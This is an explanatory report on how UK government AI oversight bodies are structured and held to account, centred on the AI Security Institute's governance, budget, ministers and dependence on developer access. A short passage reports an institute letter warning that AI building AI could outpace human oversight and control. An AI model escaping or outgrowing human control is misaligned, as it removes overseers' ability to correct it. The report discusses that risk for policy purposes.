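# In-house or at arm's length: how government AI oversight bodies are governed and held to account

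## What separates an in-house body from one at arm's length?

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, advises on or regulates artificial intelligence systems or the companies that develop them. Several governments have created one since 2023. An early one was the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its staff test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and report their findings, but they cannot give companies orders. Parliament is now debating who should have that power.

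An in-house body is a unit inside a government department, staffed by civil servants who act for a minister. An arm's-length body has its own leadership and takes some or all of its decisions without ministers. The AI Security Institute is in-house, as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. People who favour in-house bodies often argue on constitutional grounds that it is clear who answers for the body's work, because a minister runs it and Parliament can question the minister. The strength of this argument depends on how British public bodies are set up and on what answering for their work involves.

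### The UK forms of public body

No single statute sets out which kinds of public body may exist in the UK. The Cabinet Office classifies them through administrative guidance. In its 2016 *Classification Of Public Bodies*, the deciding factor is how much freedom from ministerial control a body needs to do its job.

The directorate, an ordinary division of a department under a senior civil servant, is the closest to ministers. A minister can also set up a named office or taskforce for a particular job, such as the Better Regulation Executive, without legislation. These units are not legally separate from the department, and their spending appears in its accounts. AISI is at this end of the range.

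An executive agency is a separately managed part of a department, with its own chief executive and annual accounts. It carries out the department's operations but does not advise on policy. The Cabinet Office's *Public bodies* guidance gives HM Prison and Probation Service as an example. An agency is legally part of its department, but the Cabinet Office still counts it as an arm's-length body, so a body with that label may not be legally separate from the minister's department.

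A non-ministerial department is a government department with no minister at its head. The Food Standards Agency is one, despite its name. Governments use this form where they judge direct political oversight unnecessary or inappropriate. A minister from another department usually speaks for the body in Parliament.

A non-departmental public body is further from its department and normally has its own legal personality. The Environment Agency is one example. A minister sets its strategic framework and leaves daily decisions to its board. Some of these bodies, such as the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, only give advice.

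A statutory corporation is a legal person that an Act of Parliament creates and gives its own powers. The Office of Communications Act 2002, for example, created Ofcom, the communications regulator. The term describes a body's legal origin and overlaps with the Cabinet Office's categories, since the Environment Agency is also a statutory corporation. It differs from "public corporation", a label for bodies that earn more than half their income commercially.

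This order is only rough, because a body can be farther from ministers in one respect and closer in another. In the Cabinet Office's decision chart, a non-ministerial department has more control over its policy and operations than a non-departmental public body does. But its staff are civil servants, while a non-departmental public body's staff usually are not.

### The parts of independence

*Strengthening the institutions* (Pagel, McKee and Flynn, 2025) examines six aspects of a body's independence: its basis in law, how its leaders are appointed, its lines of accountability, who sets its priorities, where its money comes from and whether it is free to publish. Of the 24 British bodies in the sample, one in three had no basis in statute, according to Lab News' *UK science institutions 'vulnerable' to political interference, warns report* (2025). Most of the bodies depended heavily on ministers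 for money. Ministers also appointed almost all of their leaders, with wide discretion over the choice.

The table below shows how the formal arrangements for appointments, staff and money vary by form of body. The first four rows follow the Cabinet Office guidance, and the last describes Ofcom.

| Form | Who appoints the leaders | Who the staff are | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate, office or taskforce | Minister or senior official | Civil servants | Department's budget |
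| Executive agency | Minister, through a civil service appointment process for the chief executive | Civil servants | Department's budget |
| Non-ministerial department | Usually the sponsoring minister, for board members | Civil servants | Usually its own budget, which Parliament votes |
| Non-departmental public body | Ministers, for the chair and non-executive members; the minister is consulted on the chief executive | Public servants, with a few exceptions | Grant from the department, sometimes levies |
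| Statutory corporation (Ofcom) | Ministers, for the chair and non-executive members | The corporation's own employees | Mostly fees from the industries it regulates |

Moving a body outward through these forms changes who employs its staff and who approves its funding, but a minister still chooses the people at the top, as every row of the second column shows. In January 2025, ministers also replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, a non-ministerial department.

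A power of direction, which lets a minister legally order a public body to do something, can also be partial. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, is a non-departmental public body, though its staff are civil servants. Ministers may give it directions about its functions in general, but the Health and Safety at Work Act forbids them to direct how it enforces the law in a particular case. It is therefore much more independent of ministers in individual enforcement cases than in its general work.

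A department can house and fund a body without controlling what it publishes. An expert committee sits inside a department, which pays for it and provides civil servants as its secretariat, but its members are outside specialists and the Cabinet Office treats their advice as politically independent. A departmental working group has much the same position in the department but lacks this independence. Expert committees are so similar to advisory non-departmental public bodies that the Cabinet Office devised six indicators to tell the two apart, including a committee's size, how long it will last and how much advice it gives.

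The Treasury advises, in a passage reproduced in the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*, that a need for independence does not determine what form a body should take, because independence comes from specifying how the body will operate. On that view, a government could keep an AI evaluator in a department and still promise its scientists the final say on their findings. It could also create a separate body that is less independent than its name suggests, because it relies on a yearly grant and the minister can dismiss its chair.

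The Treasury's point is correct but incomplete, because a body's form affects how long a promise lasts. A minister can withdraw an administrative promise to an in-house unit, whereas changing a protection in an Act generally takes new legislation. Pagel and colleagues single out the Met Office and the UK Health Security Agency as bodies that a government could dismantle with very little involvement from Parliament. Formal independence, meaning legal protection from ministers, differs from actual independence, meaning how far a body in practice decides without political influence. A unit with no formal protection may work for years without interference simply because no minister has wanted to interfere.

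### Ministers, officials and money

Ministerial responsibility is the convention that a minister answers to Parliament for what the department does. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* (2025), the government's spending rulebook, makes the minister in charge of a department responsible for its policy and business. Parliament and the press, rather than the courts, hold ministers to the convention through hostile questions, critical reports and sometimes pressure to resign.

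The convention also extends to the arm's-length bodies attached to departments. Ministers have general oversight of these bodies and may have to answer for them in Parliament. The Cabinet Office describes a minister as responsible to Parliament for the performance and effectiveness of a non-departmental public body, but not in day-to-day control of it. A minister can therefore fairly decline to answer more questions about an arm's-length body than about the department. The minister has to defend or correct a decision made inside the department, but can reply that a decision of the Environment Agency was for the agency to make. The questioner is then left to ask about the agency's appointments, budget and general record.

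Inside a department, an official acts under the minister's authority, and the official's decision counts in law as the minister's own. Lawyers call this the Carltona principle, after a case the Court of Appeal decided in 1943. The Commissioners of Works had used wartime emergency powers in 1942 to requisition a factory belonging to a food company, Carltona Ltd. A civil servant signed the notice, and the company objected that no minister had considered the matter. The court rejected that argument. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to perform in person. He tied the principle to ministerial responsibility, since a minister who left an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer for that choice in Parliament.

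The principle that officials can decide in a minister's name has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020) the Supreme Court held that a law on detention without trial in Northern Ireland required the Secretary of State to consider each detention order personally. The principle also applies only within departments, including their executive agencies, so a body with its own legal personality and statutory powers decides in its own name. If Parliament gave a Secretary of State the power to stop a company releasing an AI model, and officials in an in-house unit used it, each order would normally be the minister's decision in law, even if the minister had never seen it.

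Accountability for money works differently. Every central government organisation has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers to Parliament for its use of public resources. The Treasury appoints the permanent head of each department as its accounting officer. The permanent head normally appoints the heads of the department's agencies and other arm's-length bodies as their accounting officers, and may also appoint one for a defined part of the department's own business.

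An accounting officer has to judge spending plans against four standards:

- regularity, which means that the spending has legal, parliamentary and Treasury authority
- propriety, which means that it meets the standards of public conduct
- value for money, which the officer judges for the public finances as a whole
- feasibility, which means that the organisation can carry out the plan accurately and on time

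If a minister wants to go ahead with a plan that fails one of these, the departmental accounting officer must ask for a written direction. The officer then carries out the direction and sends the papers to the Public Accounts Committee (the MPs who examine public spending), the relevant select committee and the head of the National Audit Office. The direction is published unless the public interest requires confidentiality. A direction does not make an unlawful act lawful. The April 2026 revision of HM Treasury's *Managing public money* (2026) added guidance on novel and contentious spending, and its change note lists no changes on accounting officers.

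Placing an AI oversight body at arm's length from ministers can make it easier to identify who is accountable for its spending. An in-house unit usually comes under the permanent head of its department, who also accounts for everything else the department spends. An arm's-length body has its own accounting officer, whom the Public Accounts Committee can call to give evidence about that body alone.

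### The three tests for a separate body

UK governments start from a presumption against new arm's-length bodies. Under the Cabinet Office's approvals guidance they are a last resort. A department has to consider the alternatives, including doing the work in-house, and then win the agreement of Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury. The proposal must also pass at least one of three tests:

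1. The function is technical and needs outside expertise.
2. It has to be carried out, and the public has to see it carried out, with absolute political impartiality.
3. Someone independent of ministers has to establish facts or figures with integrity.

In *Arms Length Bodies*, a written answer for the government, Anderson (2025) confirmed that the last-resort rule and the tests still applied. The Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) points out that the tests have not changed since 2010 and calls them a poor fit for a modern state. Existing bodies also have to pass them periodically. In April 2025 the Cabinet Office went further and told departments to justify every arm's-length body or see it closed, merged or brought back in-house. The Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)* (2024) put the number of these bodies at 304 and their spending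 at more than £220 billion.

A body that tests frontier models would probably pass the first test, because few civil servants have the skills it needs, and the third, because it produces factual findings. But passing only allows a department to propose a separate body and doesn't require it to do so. A minister who sets up an in-house unit doesn't have to apply the tests. In-house is therefore the default, so an evaluator's place inside a department is weak evidence that anyone considered independence and decided against it.

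However, in its official guidance, the Treasury records Parliament's concern that moving functions to separate bodies should not reduce accountability. For that reason, it advises that a non-ministerial department is rarely the right choice. This advice depends on what "accountability" means, so the term needs a definition.

### Accountability and control

Many scholars of public administration use the definition of accountability that the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens proposed in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it briefly as "the obligation to explain and justify conduct", and in full as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. This is narrower than the usage Bovens observed, in which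 people apply the word to almost anything good in government, from openness to efficiency.

Bovens argued that the definition of accountability has to include the possibility of consequences. Without it, an official who publishes a report and one whom a committee can censure would look equally accountable. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An auditor who exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, but Parliament can press the minister, and the minister can press the head of the agency. Openness alone is not accountability, because a forum may never examine the information on a website.

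A public body usually faces several forums. Bovens distinguished five kinds:

- political forums, such as ministers and parliaments
- courts
- administrative forums, such as auditors and ombudsmen
- professional peers
- interest groups and the wider public

Under ministerial responsibility, political accountability runs up a chain. Officials account to their minister, the minister to Parliament, and members of Parliament to voters at elections. Each link is a separate relationship, and one can be strong while the next is weak.

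Control differs from accountability. A minister who has power over a body can use it beforehand, through orders, budgets or rules, without anyone having to explain their actions. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Some political scientists disagree, and he cites Arthur Lupia, who considers an agent accountable to a principal whenever the principal can exercise control over the agent. By Lupia's definition, an in-house body is almost automatically accountable to its minister, but the definition leaves open whether anyone can call the minister to account for how he or she uses that control.

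If an in-house evaluation unit finds a dangerous capability in a new AI model and the minister orders the unit's head to keep the finding secret, the minister has complete control and the head is fully accountable to the minister. For the minister to be accountable to Parliament, MPs would have to learn of the finding, get an explanation for the secrecy, and be able to sanction the minister if the explanation is poor. The power to give the order creates none of these conditions, and here the minister has used it to keep MPs from learning of the finding.

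The written direction on spending addresses this gap. When an accounting officer objects on one of the four standards and the minister insists, papers automatically go to Parliament. But this requirement applies only to those four standards, and an order to withhold a scientific finding would not necessarily breach any of them.

A body that ministers cannot direct may still have to defend its decisions before a judge, its spending before auditors and its record before a select committee. Whether these forums provide as much accountability as a minister answering in the House of Commons is an empirical question, and the answer varies between regulators.

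### Evaluators and regulators

The right distance from ministers may also depend on what the body does. An evaluator tests AI models and reports what it finds, but cannot compel or forbid anything. A regulator can make legally binding decisions about companies and penalise those that break the rules. A government can create an evaluator inside a department in weeks, because testing with a developer's consent needs no new law. But officials cannot fine a company or block a product unless Parliament has given someone the power, so creating a new regulatory power also means deciding who holds it.

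Evaluators and regulators also face different risks. An evaluator's findings are useful only if people believe them, and people will be slower to believe them if they suspect that a minister edited the text or chose the release date. Expert staff and control over publication therefore matter most to an evaluator's independence. But an evaluator that advises ministers on national security has good reason to work closely with them. A regulator decides cases in which a specific company stands to gain or lose money, so the risk is favouritism or pressure. It needs protection against orders in individual cases and against the dismissal of its head for an unwelcome decision, and companies need some way to challenge its decisions.

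The Institute for Government has proposed varying protection by function. It would let select committees veto appointments and dismissals at independent watchdogs, bodies that set regulatory regimes and guarantors of standards, but not at every public body. In separate work on inspection, the institute notes that it is difficult to regulate a service for which ministers are directly responsible. An AI regulator would face that difficulty whenever it investigated a system that a government department was using.

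The case for independence is stronger for some regulators than for others. Martin Stanley ran the Competition Commission, a forerunner of the Competition and Markets Authority, from 2004 to 2008. In *The Government has Undermined the UK's Principal Competition Authority* (2025), he accepts that the public expects politicians to answer for the regulation of schools and hospitals. He would leave competition and price control to independent bodies, because ministers are drawn to decisions that are popular in the short term and because the world's largest companies lobby so hard. Both arguments apply to frontier AI. A serious failure could harm the public so badly that voters would blame ministers whatever the statute provided, and the regulated companies would include some of the richest and best-connected in the world.

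## How is the UK's AI Security Institute governed, and who answers for it?

AISI has no founding statute. Ministers needed only an announcement to create it, rename it, set its priorities and move it to another department. Parliament could ask about these changes but did not have to approve them.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The institute began as a taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and placed in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair. It took the name Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained chair.

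In November 2024, after Labour had won that year's election, Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, said that a bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Arm's-length status would have given AISI some protection from ministers, and binding agreements would have secured its access to models if a developer changed its mind. Kyle never introduced the bill, and AISI still has neither protection.

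A few months later, Kyle changed the institute without a bill. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, he announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, he reported the change to both Houses of Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He presented the new name as a better fit for the priorities the team had always had, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. He added that bias and freedom of speech were matters for other parts of his department.

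Kyle's actions fit poorly with this account of continuity. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing AI models" from any source, whether open (anyone can download them) or closed (the developer controls who uses them). He had also launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The instruction may well have been sensible, but it is clear evidence that a minister can decide what AISI tests and that MPs hear about it afterwards.

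Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and reorganised the departments within days. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, the science department's functions would go to other departments. The Cabinet Office would take AISI, AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. The announcement gave no date for the transfer, but by late September the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's senior appointments.

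GOV.UK lists the AI Security Institute (AISI) as part of the Cabinet Office. But when AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on its own site on 30 November, the page had an out-of-date footer that still listed AISI under the science department.

Experts were divided over Burnham's reorganisation. Ball (2026) argued in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that it had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government. The Institute for Government complained that the science department had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up, and expected uncertainty and a loss of focus. Some of the work was also returning to the Cabinet Office. BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reports that Labour had moved the government's AI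 incubator and its main digital units from there to the science department in 2024.

AISI probably lost less than other units, since it moved intact and ended up nearer the Prime Minister. But the move did not end an older tension. The science department's first stated priority was economic growth through science and technology, so AISI had always shared a department with officials whose job was to promote the industry it tests. Its current department also houses a new AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 one, that runs the government's overall AI strategy and has growth among its aims.

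### Directors, a vice-chair and the Prime Minister's adviser

Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, run the institute. It also has a chair and a vice-chair, titles more common in arm's-length bodies. No statute sets duties or a fixed term for either post, protects the holders from dismissal or specifies who appoints them. Ministers and senior officials therefore choose them, under the general rule for units inside a department.

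The vice-chair is Jade Leung, who helped establish the institute. Until the end of September 2026 she held two full-time posts, as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gave personal circumstances as the reason she stepped back from both.

Leung's double role gave AISI unusually good access to the Prime Minister. A finding from a unit inside a department normally goes up through a director general and the permanent head to a minister, who decides whether to take it to Number 10. Leung could tell the Prime Minister herself, and she knew the technical work well enough to explain how much could be concluded from a result. For most of that time AISI was still in the science department, so she also linked the department with Number 10, whose staff might otherwise have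 communicated by memo.

She was correspondingly close to the government's other aims. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for building up AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres. She was therefore responsible both for testing developers' models and for helping ministers attract investment in AI. That doesn't mean she softened a finding, but outsiders had no way to check, because the person who might have objected to political pressure on the tests was also the Prime Minister's adviser.

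Leung's new posts reduce the overlap but do not end it. She is now both vice-chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, and she has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Burnham promised to appoint a new Adviser on AI separately. If that person has no job at AISI, the institute will have a clearer identity but a weaker link to the Prime Minister.

### The budget

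Since its initial funding, AISI's money has come in sums announced by Chancellors. Rachel Reeves pledged it £240 million at the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Her successor, John Healey, announced a further increase on 24 October 2026 as part of a package of AI measures for growth and security, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports that the package included £120 million for AISI, £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million more for a fund that invests in AI companies.

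The increase shows that being in-house has not left AISI short of money, but the money is hard to trace. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a press release issued by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, gives £500 million as the Budget's new spending on testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and £200 million as the equivalent sum at the previous spending review. The £200 million is less than Reeves had pledged to AISI alone, so the two figures must count different things. AISI has no separate accounts that would explain the difference.

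Responsibility for that spending also changed hands abruptly. Emran Mian, then permanent head of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out who accounted for its money in the *DSIT accounting officer system statement 2026*, dated 14 July 2026. His list of the department's arm's-length bodies includes the Met Office and the Information Commissioner's Office, each with its own accounting officer. AISI is not on the list because it was part of the core department. It came under what Mian called a "management cascade", which ran from him through directors general to directors and their deputies. He acknowledged that in a large department it is not always obvious who is accountable for money at each level. Eight days after the date of the statement, Burnham announced the end of the department.

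### Which minister answers?

Between February 2025 and April 2026, four ministers in the science department spoke for AISI in Parliament: Kyle, Feryal Clark, Baroness Lloyd of Effra and Narayan. On 20 July 2026 Burnham promoted Narayan, whose junior post had already covered the institute, to be the first AI minister of cabinet rank, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). He is the natural person for MPs to question about AISI's routine work.

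On the largest questions, though, Burnham now answers for AISI himself. He has announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and he has spoken for AISI before MPs. He has also given it work. On 30 November his office announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and that he was making its expertise available to other governments. No minister has more power to act on AISI's advice, but MPs have less time with a Prime Minister than with any other minister and must spend most of it on other subjects.

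Select committees, the groups of MPs who question ministers and publish reports, mostly follow departments in the Commons, so moving AISI between departments complicates their scrutiny of it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had examined AISI through the science department and knew it best, but a minister moved the institute in a day. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which ordinarily examines the Cabinet Office, has no particular expertise in AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026) records that on 3 August Onwurah took up the reorganisation with all three departments that had inherited the science department's work.

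### Three questions about legal powers

Members of both Houses have asked ministers whether AISI will get legal powers. An MP asked this directly on 10 July 2025. Clark (2025) replied eight days later, in *AI Security Institute*, that most AI systems should come under expert regulators "at the point of use", but did not mention AISI's powers.

A peer raised the question again that October, asking about "binding regulatory functions". Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said the institute was committed to rigorous research, repeated the earlier statement about existing regulators and said the government wanted the UK to be ready for the changes AI would bring. In April 2026 another MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AISI's role was to build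 evidence for government decisions and to help make AI more secure.

The three ministers neither refused nor made a commitment. The regulation at the point of use that they all argued for works for a bank that scores loan applications with AI, because a financial regulator already supervises the bank. But it doesn't cover a developer that is training a model and has not yet sold it, which is when AISI's early tests matter most. Several proposals would now give AISI or another body binding powers over developers.

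Narayan's answer also contained the main official evidence that the voluntary approach works. He said AISI had tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that developers had changed models before release because of its findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also judge AISI highly effective and say it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities. That count comes from the science department's annual report, so both it and Narayan's claims come from the department that ran the institute. They are plausible, since developers have their own reasons to fix flaws before customers find them.

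### What rests on developers' goodwill

AISI relies on the goodwill of the leading developers for early access to models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and only legislation could change that. It can study open models without permission and, like any customer, test closed ones after release. But it needs the developer's consent to examine a closed model before release, and this is the part of its work that could prevent harm, because there is still time to alter the model or delay its release.

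That consent faltered in September 2026. *Politico* reported on the 24th that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished reviewing them. A headline quotation in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gave the reason as "because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received them, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

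The companies agreed to this request without objection, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Politico* reporting relayed in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

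The Trump administration reversed its decision after 17 days, according to an 11 October *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers were again allowed to give AISI early access to their models, but they were not required to.

Putting AISI at arm's length from British ministers would not have prevented any of this. Without the power to demand models, it would still have lost access, because the pressure came from another government and fell on the companies. The public record does not show whether belonging to the Prime Minister's own department helped or hurt AISI. It may have helped, since the dispute was between governments and a head of government could take it up. It may also have hurt, because a White House wary of foreign officials has more reason to object to a unit of the British state than to an independent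 laboratory.

The episode also shows a limit of ministerial responsibility. Narayan or Burnham could explain to MPs what AISI did with the models it received, but neither could have ordered Anthropic to supply one. The decision that most affected AISI's work during those 17 days was therefore up to people who do not answer to Parliament.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should do more work that does not depend on it. They suggest that AISI help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, drawing on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. This would make AISI more secure as an organisation but do little to protect the public from a dangerous closed model. It would also take AISI beyond its present remit, which they accept would need a political decision.

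### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell warned the Prime Minister in a four-page letter that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. They wrote that it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI without any human involvement. They believed, also with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

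The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees. Liam Byrne, one of its members, asked how the government would respond to AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. Burnham read out two passages of the letter and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript Byrne posted that evening, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office published it on GOV.UK that afternoon as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and AISI posted its own copy. By eight in the evening Burnham had also sent the committee a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

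Officials' advice to a Prime Minister normally stays private. Because this letter was published, MPs know what the government's own experts told Burnham and when. If he does little about it, they can quote the warning back to him. Other scientists can read how the directors expressed AISI's judgement and how unsure they were, so they can say so if it turns out to be wrong.

The letter is weaker as a precedent. Burnham chose to release it, and no rule would have stopped him from withholding it. Its release also suited him, because he used the hearing to launch four principles for keeping humans in control of AI and to prepare for Britain's presidency of the G20, and an alarming letter from his own scientists supported his case. A harder test would be a letter that embarrassed the government, for instance by reporting a serious flaw in a system that a department had just bought. AISI's directors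 have no legal right to publish such a letter against a minister's wishes.

One of the four principles was that independent experts should check whether developers manage their risks well, possibly from inside the companies. Burnham has offered AISI's help with independent evaluation of this kind. AISI is independent of the developers in that it belongs to none of them, but they control its access, and it is not independent of Burnham.

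### Bovens's definition applied to AISI

The table below takes Bovens's definition of accountability element by element and applies it to the two links between AISI and Parliament.

| Element | AISI to ministers | Ministers to Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | Clear: two directors, under the AI minister and the Prime Minister | Ministers are identifiable; the move blurred which committee should question them |
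| Duty to explain | Full, because AISI's staff are civil servants | By convention only, with no duty to publish findings |
| Questions | At any time | Regular, but ministers can reply without answering |
| Judgement | Yes, with AISI's full evidence | Yes, on the evidence that ministers release |
| Consequences | Ministers can change its remit, budget, leaders and location | Criticism and political pressure |

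AISI's relationship with ministers has every element of accountability. If anything, the last element, consequences, is too strong, because ministers can impose all of them without giving a reason that anyone else can test.

The gaps are in how AISI is held to account by Parliament. The most serious is that no one has a duty to explain what AISI has found, and MPs cannot ask about tests they don't know about. A select committee can invite AISI's directors to give evidence, but this is of limited help because civil servants normally appear on their minister's behalf. Mian noted an exception for officials in charge of major projects, who account to Parliament directly. Ministers could make a similar arrangement for AISI's directors without an Act, but a later minister could withdraw it just as easily.

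Parliament also has limited power to impose consequences. MPs can embarrass a minister who ignores AISI or puts pressure on it, and in a grave case they might force a resignation. But they cannot remove AISI's directors or restore research that a minister has stopped, and they vote on its funding only as part of its department's budget.

By the same definition, developers are barely accountable to AISI. The institute can question a company and judge its model, but the company has no legal duty to explain anything and AISI cannot penalise it. A bad result has consequences for the developer only if a minister, a customer or the public learns of it and acts.

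## What can ministers do to an arm's-length regulator, including removing its head?

Ministers can replace AISI's directors or redirect its work without meeting any test that Parliament has set. They have less freedom with an arm's-length regulator, because an Act usually sets the regulator's duties and limits when ministers may remove its head. They can still influence it in at least eight ways, which the table lists roughly from mildest to strongest.

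| Tool | Who can use it | Main limit | Does it reach single decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and meetings | Any minister | No legal force | Not formally, though a private conversation can touch on a case |
| Strategic steer | The minister responsible for the regulator | The regulator's duties in law come first | No, only general priorities |
| Budget | The Treasury and the responsible minister, often with a vote in Parliament | Weaker where industry fees pay for the regulator | Indirectly, by limiting how many cases it can afford |
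| Appointment and reappointment | Usually the responsible minister | Fixed terms, appointment rules and sometimes a hearing before MPs | No, but it settles who will make them |
| Power of direction | The minister named in the Act | The purposes and procedures in the Act | Sometimes |
| Removal of the head | Usually the minister who made the appointment | Any grounds listed in the Act | No |
| Merger or abolition | The government, normally with Parliament | Usually needs a new Act if an Act created the body | It can end cases or move them elsewhere |
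| New law | Parliament, usually on a government bill | Votes in both Houses | It can, but rarely does |

Ministers' milder tools work largely because ministers also have stronger ones. The head of a regulator can ignore a minister's letter without breaking the law, but the same minister may later decide whether that person gets a second term.

### Letters and the strategic steer

On 24 December 2024 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, wrote to regulators with his Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asking for ideas to raise economic growth. The energy and water regulators were among the recipients, and they had until mid-January to reply, according to the BBC's *Starmer asks UK regulators for ideas to boost growth*.

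In *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, asked ministers in return to accept that it would take greater risks, and said that deep reform depended on this. If a firm later failed under lighter supervision, the FCA could point to that exchange. Sam Woods, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, had offered five changes in reply to ministers' request and was still writing to them about it a year later (Woods, 2025).

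A strategic steer is a published statement of the priorities a minister wants a regulator to take into account. The government normally issues one to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in each Parliament. According to Weil's *A new dawn, a new day for UK merger control*, lawyers often treated earlier steers as little more than reminders of the government's wider aims. Ministers drafted a more demanding steer in February 2025 and completed it that May. They told the CMA to consider growth and investment when it chose and decided cases, and to work with businesses more quickly and cooperatively. A steer like this can influence the outcome of many cases without mentioning specific ones.

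### Budgets, appointments and directions

A tight budget can weaken enforcement and give companies less to fear from a regulator, even if no minister takes an interest in a particular case. The CMA had planned a team of 200 to run its new powers over the largest digital companies. By early 2026 it had 62, which was 16% fewer than when the powers came into force, according to Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*. MPs traced a 10% cut in the CMA's overall staff to a budgeting error, so the shortage isn't good evidence that ministers were punishing it.

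Under the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, Schedule 4* (2013), the Business Secretary appoints the CMA's chair, its chief executive, the rest of its board and the panel of experts who decide the largest merger cases. The chair and chief executive serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. Panel members serve for up to eight years and cannot have a second term, except to finish a case they have started. A chair who hopes to stay on could therefore lose reappointment by annoying a minister, a risk that panel members do not face.

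Ministers can gradually change even the panel. The BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reported that 11 of its 33 members were due to leave in 2025, so a minister could lawfully choose the successors to a third of the panel within about a year.

Powers of direction vary from Act to Act. Ministers can direct the Health and Safety Executive, but not on individual enforcement cases. In merger law, a minister can take over the final decision on an individual case if it raises a public interest listed in the Enterprise Act 2002, such as the stability of the financial system. Peter Mandelson, then Business Secretary, used this power in October 2008 to let Lloyds TSB buy HBOS, a failing bank, although the Office of Fair Trading had warned of harm to competition.

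Mandelson overrode the competition authorities far more directly than a steer could have. But he made the decision in his own name and gave reasons, so MPs knew whom to question and objectors could challenge him before a tribunal. Ministers who take political control of a single case can therefore be quite accountable for it, provided they have to act openly.

### The removal of Marcus Bokkerink

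The CMA examines mergers, investigates anti-competitive conduct and enforces consumer law. Marcus Bokkerink became its chair in September 2022 on a five-year contract, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers oust CMA chair*. He left in January 2025, with more than two and a half years left on his contract.

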